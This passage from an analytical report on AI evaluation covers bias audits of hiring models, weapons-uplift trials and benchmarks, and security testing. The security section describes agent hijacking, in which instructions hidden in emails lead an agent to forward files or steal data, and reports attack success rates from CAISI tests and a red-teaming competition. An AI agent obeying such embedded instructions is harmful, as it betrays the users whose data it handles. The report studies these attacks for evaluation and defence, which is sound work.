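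These gaps come from the groups' different proportions of qualified people, not from a fault in the tool. If a share r of a group is qualified, the tool accepts 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r), or 0.1 + 0.7r, of that group, so the acceptance rate rises with r. Making acceptance rates equal while keeping error rates equal would require accepting qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make the tool useless. The share of accepted applicants who are qualified, 0.8r ÷ (0.1 + 0.7r), also rises with r.

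If a guidance document limited any gap between groups to 5 percentage points without naming a metric, the tool would pass on error rates, where the gap is zero, and fail on acceptance rates, where it is 21 points. If the limit applied to every metric, even a perfect tool would fail, because accepting every qualified applicant and nobody else would mean accepting 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

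A threshold is therefore meaningful only once someone has chosen the metric, and meeting a threshold on one metric can worsen the results on others. The employer could match group A's acceptance rate by accepting 45 people from group B, made up of all 20 qualified applicants and 25 of the 80 unqualified ones. But only 44 per cent of those accepted from group B would then be qualified, and an unqualified applicant would have a 31 per cent chance of acceptance in group B, compared with 10 per cent in group A.

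Regulators have sometimes made this choice for a particular kind of decision. In 1978, US agencies adopted guidelines that treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact in employment. Group B's rate is 53 per cent of group A's, so the tool would fail this test. Failing the test triggered further investigation, and an employer could still defend the practice by showing that it was related to the job.

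The figures for qualified applicants may be wrong. If the employer bases them on past managers' reviews, and those managers were prejudiced against group B, more than 20 of group B's applicants may be able to do the job. Equal error rates would then hide unequal treatment, much as using predicted costs as a measure of need led US health systems to underestimate how much care Black patients needed.

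Some benchmarks use a metric without settling such questions. DecodingTrust-Fair has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details that include race and gender, then applies demographic parity to the predictions. A model that has learned more about existing income inequality may predict more accurately but get a worse fairness score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports that rankings on this test were negatively related to knowledge benchmarks, and that this relationship was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

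### Matched applications in hiring

Labour economists avoid some of these difficulties by sending employers pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, which is associated with a particular race or gender. Because the two applicants have the same qualifications, the researchers can count how often they get different answers without deciding who is qualified or how many people from each group an employer should accept.

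Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models from eight providers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictional applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether to offer an applicant a telephone interview.

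GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs gave white names an advantage of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. In the field experiment whose design Gao and colleagues followed, human recruiters at 108 large US companies favoured white names by about 1.6 points.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

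Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal in the direction of bias between generations of models. There is strong evidence that later models no longer favour white names in this test, but the starting point of the supposed trend is based on a single model. The researchers also used one prompt, allowed only one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning in the newer OpenAI models. A company's recruitment software may work quite differently.

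Keita and colleagues got a different result by asking for a different output. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. They ran each model in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the average difference was $899.

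Names explain only part of that gap. Keita and colleagues also put words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones, to reflect how people often describe men and women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Whether a higher salary for a "decisive" applicant is gender bias depends on whether the evaluator treats the word as a fact about the applicant or as part of a stereotype.

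*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some models to favour non-white candidates, whereas language about cultural fit led to penalties for them. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added realistic context to a hiring task. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

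Some audits find no statistically significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who published their plan before collecting data on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Having the models rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' apparent demographics did.

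A single audit therefore can't show that a model hires fairly. It can show how one model responds to a particular prompt, type of job advertisement and answer format, so an employer would have to repeat the test with its own set-up. Matching applicants on qualifications also misses any disadvantage that comes from the qualifications themselves. If a tool gives extra weight to unpaid internships, two applicants with identical qualifications will get the same score, but people who could not afford to work without pay will still do worse.

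### The dispute over what counts as bias

The US government has its own definition of bias. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order targets developers who build partisan judgments into a model, suppress facts about race or sex, or manipulate how the races and sexes appear in its output. It cites an image generator that changed the race of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. The order sets no test or maximum score, and vendors can comply partly by disclosing a model's instructions and evaluation results.

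Researchers have tried several ways of measuring political bias, and each depends on a definition of neutral. The Political Compass Test is a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave it to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 variations in features such as wording and answer format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions depended heavily on the instructions, the language and the format. Even a stable position would show bias only if the questionnaire's centre were neutral, and its designers chose that centre.

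*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' votes with those of real parties. This ties the measurement to actual politics, but a position in the middle of one country's parliament may be at the edge of another's.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses matched cases, as hiring audits do, so it does not need to define a political centre. It gives models legally equivalent scenarios about different countries and compares the answers. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 per cent for the other models. The method works when people agree that the cases are equivalent, which is harder to establish for two parties' economic policies. It can also conflict with the order's truthfulness requirement, since a model that treats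 two factual claims alike is wrong if only one of them is true.

Civil-rights groups are more concerned with discrimination against the people AI systems affect. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations ask NIST to include tests for disparate treatment and disparate impact in NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (31 March 2026). They define disparate treatment as different outputs for identical inputs across groups that civil-rights law protects. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that treats everyone alike has worse results for one group, as the screening tool might if it accepted a smaller share of group B.

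NFHA tried the draft guidance on models that recommend houses to buyers, checking for racial steering, in which an agent directs people to different neighbourhoods according to race. It concluded that choosing what to measure was the most important decision, because even a well-run evaluation can miss discrimination if it wasn't set up to look for it. Existing housing benchmarks were not designed to detect steering. When staff checked the raw data by hand, they found fabricated answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

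The coalition wants NIST to support benchmarks for housing, lending, employment and other areas where decisions have serious consequences. It also asks for field tests, monitoring after release, and results broken down by protected group. Like the executive order, the letter does not propose a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

The order opposes discrimination by race or sex, so a model that favours Black-named applicants over otherwise identical white-named ones would be biased under both sides' definitions. The two sides disagree more about disparate impact. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on it, while the coalition wants NIST to explicitly require testing for it.

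They could also disagree about the image generator. If its developer raised the share of women among pictures of judges from 20 to 50 per cent, that would correct the kind of underrepresentation NIST described as harmful in 2024. A federal buyer might regard the same change as manipulating the representation of the sexes. Both sides could accept the count, so counting more pictures would not settle their disagreement.

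## Weapons misuse: question sets and trials with people

Everyone agrees that a chemical or biological attack is harmful, so evaluators of weapons misuse avoid the disputes over definitions that divide people who measure bias. But there are almost no attacks to study, so these evaluators have to measure something that would come before an attack, such as how well a model answers questions or how much it helps people in a laboratory, and infer the risk from the results.

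### The person, the obstacles and the baseline

An attack requires intent, materials, practical skill, and enough time to fail and start again without getting caught. A language model mainly offers knowledge. It may also save time or help someone learn, but it does not supply materials or equipment.

The value of that knowledge depends on what the person could find without the model. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if someone has the right knowledge, materials and skill, and that these are independent. With invented probabilities of 50 per cent for knowledge and 10 per cent each for materials and skill, the chance of success is 0.5 per cent. A model that supplied all the missing knowledge would double it to 1 per cent. For someone with only a 1 per cent chance of finding the knowledge unaided, the same model, with the same score on a set of questions, would raise the chance of success a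 hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1 per cent.

Evaluators therefore have to decide whom they are worried about. The AI company Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, relates to the synthesis of existing weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 ones. A trial with students is poor evidence about CB-2, because students could not do most of what a well-resourced team does, with or without a model.

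The baseline has also become harder to define. Internet search was an obvious choice in 2023, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers who want a group without AI have to block those answers. The right baseline depends on the question. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the risk needs a comparison group without AI. A developer deciding whether to release one more model may prefer a comparison group that uses the models already available, since people would still have those if the new one were withheld.

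The developer's comparison can miss a gradual increase. If each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before it, no single release looks alarming, but the chance rises about 2.6-fold overall (1.1¹⁰).

### DualChem and the Virology Capabilities Test

Question sets are the least expensive way to test for weapons misuse. DualChem, released in October 2026, is the first benchmark from a partnership between CAISSI and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts compiled 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. Scale says that existing benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic dual-use questions, whose answers could help either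 a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. On average they answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. If the 600 questions were a random sample of a larger pool, the 95 per cent interval for a score of 67 per cent would run from about 63 to 71 per cent, so the gap between the best models and the average is unlikely to be due to the particular questions the experts wrote. It is less clear what a score of 67 per cent means for safety. A score for working chemists would show whether the questions are hard, and a score for novices with a search engine would show how much the model adds.

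Scale also compared the models' refusals with their own ratings of each question's risk and benefit, and FedScoop reports that it found no relationship. A cautious model should refuse questions that it rates as high in risk and low in benefit, and answer those that it rates as low in risk and high in benefit. The models answered most questions even when they had identified them as potentially dual-use, and their severity ratings differed considerably from the experts'.

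Developers therefore have reason not to rely on a model's own assessment of risk as a safeguard. The high rate of answers is harder to judge because the questions are ambiguous by design. Most people who ask them in real life may have good reasons, and a model that refused every question would not help those people.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. FedScoop explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, which is a lower standard than help beyond what the person could look up. A question set measures how accurately a model answers, but it can't measure either kind of help because no novice takes part.

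The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and includes a human baseline. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models, scored about 44 per cent.

The experts scored low partly because the marking requires respondents to select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole set right only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Virologists can therefore average 22 per cent and still judge most individual statements correctly. The comparison with o3 is still fair because the same rule applied to both.

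A high score on either test does not show whether a novice would benefit. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know enough to ask them. An expert would check a wrong answer and ask again, but a beginner may not notice the error. A written test also cannot show whether someone can physically carry out the advice.

### The studies behind the 2024 guidance

Researchers can test whether a model helps people by giving it to some participants and not others. NIST relied on two such studies from January 2024 when it wrote in the Profile that language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked about a dozen small teams to plan a fictional biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference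 between the two groups.

At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These studies are now of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the participants produced written plans and answers rather than laboratory work. Even at the time, "minimal" was too strong a word for the data. With a dozen teams, only a very large difference would have stood out from ordinary variation, so the RAND result was also compatible with a moderate effect.

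### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dual-use biology in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. This trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks from June to August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which made up a core sequence. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

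A computer program randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For the second group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning their group. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what the models could contribute rather than how well the filters worked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

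Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the whole core sequence as their main outcome. The table gives the results for that outcome and some of the others.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet alone | Ratio (95% interval, or P value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
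| The same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Core sequence, estimated from a statistical model of all the tasks | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, from the same statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the interval is too wide to show much about AI's effect. It ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

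The interval is wide because so few people finished. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂), where a and b are the numbers who finished and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 4 and 5 finishers it is 0.65, nearly all of which comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5. With 40 and 50 finishers in the same groups, it would have been 0.14, and the interval would have run from about 0.60 to 1.03. Two more finishers in the AI group would have been enough to move the ratio itself from 0.79 to 1.18.

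Fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the observed rate of 6.6 per cent without AI, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

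A small trial can provide more information if it measures less rare outcomes. The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated a probability of about 86 per cent that AI helps with a typical task of this kind. Their best estimate of the effect was 1.4-fold, and an effect above 2.6-fold was unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a registered analysis.

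The AI group also got further within the tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who never starts a task also misses all of its later steps.

The lower P value for regular attenders also deserves some caution, because excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives, and the researchers tested four tasks separately. A simple correction for four tests would require a P value below 0.0125. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably gave these novices modest help, though they may have given none.

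### Why the benchmark scores did not carry over

The effect was small even though the researchers had picked models that did well on biology benchmarks, including the VCT. This may be partly because a text conversation is a poor way to learn a manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants also varied greatly in how they used AI. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded a picture of their work. In the one task with enough successes to check, heavier users did not do significantly better.

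Hong and colleagues draw two possible conclusions, which the trial can't distinguish between. Benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps a beginner, or the trial may understate how much it could help one after more practice. The first would be mildly reassuring, but the second would mean that the risk could grow without any new model, as people get better at using AI.

The study also omitted some obstacles. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Real novices would probably finish less often than the participants did. But the ratio between the groups' completion rates could be higher or lower in reality, depending on how much AI helps with the parts the study omitted.

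AI made a much larger difference when novices worked entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds for 5 per cent accuracy (0.05 ÷ 0.95) by 4.16 gives odds equivalent to about 18 per cent accuracy, 3.6 times as high. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value for no effect.

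The contrast is most likely due to the kind of task. In a computer task, the answer is the product, so a novice can succeed by submitting what the model wrote. On the questions that the study took from the VCT, high scores by novices with AI may mostly reflect the model's own performance. The one exception was a test with long written answers, on which novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. Evaluators can learn a good deal from computer tasks about whether AI helps with planning or analysis, but Hong and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to the laboratory.

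### A trial takes longer than a generation of models

Hong and colleagues finished collecting data on 22 August 2025 and published their results on 18 February 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 in the seventh week of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the AI group didn't use the same models throughout.

Releases have not slowed since. Anthropic (2026) had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 by 25 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 came in November. An eight-week trial of Mythos 5 that began on 25 June would have ended less than two weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, with all the analysis still to do. A trial on this scale therefore can't be a condition for releasing each model unless developers are willing to wait for it.

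A trial with people can still help calibrate the quick tests. If researchers repeated the same trial every year or two and ran the quick tests on the same models, they could learn how much people's success tends to rise when benchmark scores rise. Developers could then use the quick tests with more confidence between trials. This only works if the tasks stay the same, and at present each team designs its own.

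For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The solutions the paper documents include standard libraries of tasks and "versioned" infrastructure, which means recording each version of the test equipment so that researchers could tell which model a participant was using on a given day. Shared tasks would also let researchers combine trials. Four trials of about 150 people each would come close to the sample needed to detect a doubling, if the models were similar enough to pool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more detail in 33 guidelines adapted from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

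Official guidance is at an earlier stage. The US AI Safety Institute issued NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* as a second public draft in January 2025. NIST announced a draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, in November 2026, and it is still open for comment.

### How developers decide

Developers have to set their safeguards before anyone has run a trial like this. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level that required them. Hong and colleagues tested models from the Opus 4 series, among others, that summer. Their result would not have settled whether the protections were needed, since it is compatible with both no help at all and a doubling of a novice's chances. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a lack of evidence leads to more protection than it would if a developer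 required proof of danger first.

In November 2026, Anthropic faced a similar decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The main published evidence comes from an exercise in which people used the model to write reports on set scenarios and graders scored them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how novel an idea was and which technical details mattered.

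The time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but the plans' feasibility stayed low. A team that produces an unworkable plan three weeks sooner is not much closer to a weapon. Anthropic gave more weight to feasibility, which seems right for a threshold about replacing rare expertise.

Participants' statements about what they could have done alone are the weakest part of the evidence, because they are guesses used in place of a comparison group. In the laboratory trial, between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think that it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Either at least one group was wrong, or the answer depended on something other than the model.

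Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but not with how the company reached it. He complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what higher number would have crossed the threshold, and describes such judgements as ultimately a matter of "vibes". He also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. He expects someone will eventually find a way round the failures of judgement that now hold the models back.

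The exercise itself supports that doubt. Teams reported significant operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools rather than to the model. If so, a software update could improve the results without any change to the model, and a test run before the update would no longer apply. The scores are therefore closer to a lower limit on what a team could achieve than to an estimate of it. However, a model that has never produced a report scoring above 3 out of 10 would have to improve a great deal, and a developer that repeats the exercise for every release has a reasonable chance of noticing a gradual rise.

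A published trigger would make the judgement easier to check. For example, Anthropic could say that it would treat a model as having crossed the threshold if any team scored 6 out of 10 for feasibility. The trigger would be partly arbitrary, because nobody has shown that 6 is the right number or that graders use the scale the same way from year to year, but people could still tell whether a model had met it.

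Caution also has drawbacks, which are easier to measure than its benefits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply. Deciding how strict Fable's filters should be is separate from deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic adjusted an earlier version, Fable 5, to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

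A company can count the students and doctors whose harmless questions its filter blocks, and those people complain, but it can't count the attacks the filter prevented. This will tend to push developers towards looser filters even when they are acting in good faith. The change in August may still have been right, since a filter that mostly stops harmless questions protects nobody in those cases. To judge the change, an outsider would also need the share of dangerous requests that the filter stopped before and after it.

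### Secrecy and replication

Nearly all the public evidence concerns biology, with some on chemistry. Radiological and nuclear weapons have no well-known public equivalent of DualChem or the laboratory trial, and Anthropic's two CB thresholds do not cover them. Part of the reason is that US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private researcher, so a public set of questions would be very hard to write. States also guard the materials closely, so a test of knowledge would be a weaker measure of the risk. Governments may well run their own tests, but the public can't tell how much they have measured or what they found.

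In biology and chemistry, evaluators have more choice about what to publish. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that it was essential for DualChem to use questions that models had never seen. Keeping the questions private protects the test from contamination, but it also stops other researchers from checking them for the kinds of error that audits have found in public benchmarks.

Uplift studies have the same problem, and researchers often leave out important details of their methods for safety reasons. Hong and colleagues were unusually open. They registered their plan in advance and published how many people succeeded at each task, after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts approved publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the study and had a representative on the board. It had no authority over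 the study's design, which is easier to believe because the plan was registered in advance.

The trial's counts, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, were more informative than its headline finding. Anyone who read only that AI made "no significant difference" might have been reassured, but a reader with the counts can calculate the confidence interval and see that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the rate. Publishing the counts gave attackers no useful information.

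The case for secrecy is much stronger for task contents and for records of what the models told participants, but another team cannot repeat a study exactly without them. Rather than publish this material, an evaluator could share it in confidence with a second, vetted laboratory, which would repeat the trial and publish only its own counts. That would be expensive, and the public would be relying on two organisations instead of one. But an error in the first laboratory's scoring would have a good chance of being found, which it does not have now.

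Thresholds are the easiest part to publish, because knowing that a developer would act at 6 out of 10 would not help anyone make a weapon. The more serious objection is to giving developers a target to stay below, perhaps by recruiting weaker teams or giving them less time, but secrecy does not prevent this when developers set their own thresholds and already know the number. It only prevents outsiders from noticing when a developer does it.

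## Information security: adversarial tests

Security testers, unlike evaluators of weapons misuse, can attack a real AI system and see what happens. They work in what NIST calls a "mature field with widely accepted and standardized practices". Yet in the Profile, NIST gave them a list of attacks to try but no scoring rule, baseline or threshold.

Information security is mature mostly in its practices and much less in its measurements. Security engineers know how to install updates, restrict access to files and keep logs, but they can rarely calculate a company's chance of a break-in next year. The numbers they do have often describe the attacker's effort. For instance, guessing a 128-bit encryption key takes about 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, though breaking the encryption would take less effort if someone found a better method than guessing.

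Some of these practices also work less well for generative AI. When testers find a flaw in ordinary software, a programmer can usually correct the code and check that the attack no longer works. But an AI agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the emails or files it is working on as one combined input. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email, and if the developer blocks one wording, the attacker can try many others.

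### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

NIST combines two risks under information security, and each needs its own test.

| | AI that helps attackers | AI systems that attackers target |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much more can someone do to other people's computers with the model? | How easily can someone make the system misbehave or give up its data? |
| Test | The model, or a person using it, tries to break into practice systems | Testers attack the system while it does ordinary work |
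| Baseline | The same attacker with the tools and models already available | The same work done by an older system or an employee |
| Also needed | How much computing the model could use, and whether its safeguards were on | How much ordinary work the system still completes |

A good result for one risk is no evidence about the other. A model too weak to break into computer systems may still forward a user's files to a stranger if an email contains instructions to do so.

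The baseline for attackers rises quickly because anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Withholding a model therefore gives defenders several more months, and a test conducted a year later needs a stronger baseline.

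Comparing an AI agent under attack with an employee doing the same job is useful but difficult. Suppose 2 per cent of malicious emails trick an agent that handles invoices, while 5 per cent trick the clerk who used to do the job. The agent is safer per email, but a clerk who receives 500 versions of the same strange request will probably become suspicious, while the agent may treat each one as new. The comparison also needs to include the amount of work completed, because an agent could avoid being tricked by refusing to open any email, but it would then be useless.

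### What a success rate leaves out

An adversarial test gives a lower bound on a system's weakness. Against a well-informed attacker, that weakness is the chance that the most effective possible attack succeeds. Testers try only some attacks and may miss the most effective one, so the system's weakness may be greater than they measure.

The bound is unreliable if testers try many useless attacks and report only the most successful one, because chance will inflate the result. They should therefore repeat that attack on fresh tasks. The bound also applies only to the system they tested. A company's product may have other protections that make it harder to attack than the bare model.

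Success rates also mean little without the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent after ten attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. A vendor could therefore report that the system resists 99 per cent of attempts, while a critic could use the same test to report a 95 per cent chance of breaking it within 300 attempts.

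The formula also shows that limiting attempts can help as much as improving the model. If the system locks an attacker out after three failures, the chance of success stays at about 3 per cent. But real attempts are rarely independent. A repeated message may keep failing for the same reason, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Test results should therefore report the testers' skill, time and access to the system as well as the number of attempts.

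### The agent-hijacking tests

The experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published in January 2025, show how much testers' effort can change a result. They tested agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through material, such as an email, that an agent reads while working for its user. The researchers used AgentDojo, a public test with four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, and the test records whether the agent carries out the attacker's task instead or as well.

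The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about where an agent is used.

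A company that ran only the public test would have reported 11 per cent. That figure was accurate for old attacks, but the figure for a determined attacker was seven times as high. The model is now obsolete, but contamination with published attacks can cause the same error in tests of newer models.

The researchers also looked at five attacks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files. The average success rate was 57 per cent on a single attempt and 80 per cent within 25 attempts. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of success per attempt and the attempts were independent, 25 attempts would practically always succeed. The 80 per cent figure therefore implies that some attacks kept failing. For example, single-attempt rates of 90, 90, 80, 25 and 0 per cent average 57 per cent, and after 25 independent attempts the average is 80 per cent.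 A company could not tell from either average whether the attack that never works is the harmless email or the theft.

A public competition later produced far more attempts. Dziemian (2026), writing for the organiser, Gray Swan, counts 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models.

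That conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because with roughly 21,000 attacks per model, even a model that failed only once in 7,000 attempts would have had a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI found that these were large and that more capable models were not consistently more robust. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A tester with a small budget could therefore find more weaknesses by reusing attacks developed against a robust model than by collecting ones that worked on a weak model.

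### Tests of offensive capability

Evaluators mostly estimate how much a model could help an attacker by letting it work alone on practice targets. This measures what the model can do by itself, not uplift, which is how much it adds to what an attacker can do. An expert may only save time by using a model, while a novice may gain a new ability.

The UK's AISI tests models on narrow tasks, which each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent on average and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. Even if all 95 tasks had been at that level, the standard error for each model would have been almost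 5 percentage points, so the 2.8-point gap is too small to rank the two with confidence.

UK AISI also converts results into a time horizon, which uses human experts as the baseline. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in its set. It capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that the cap understates what leading models can do, so the time horizon is also a lower bound.

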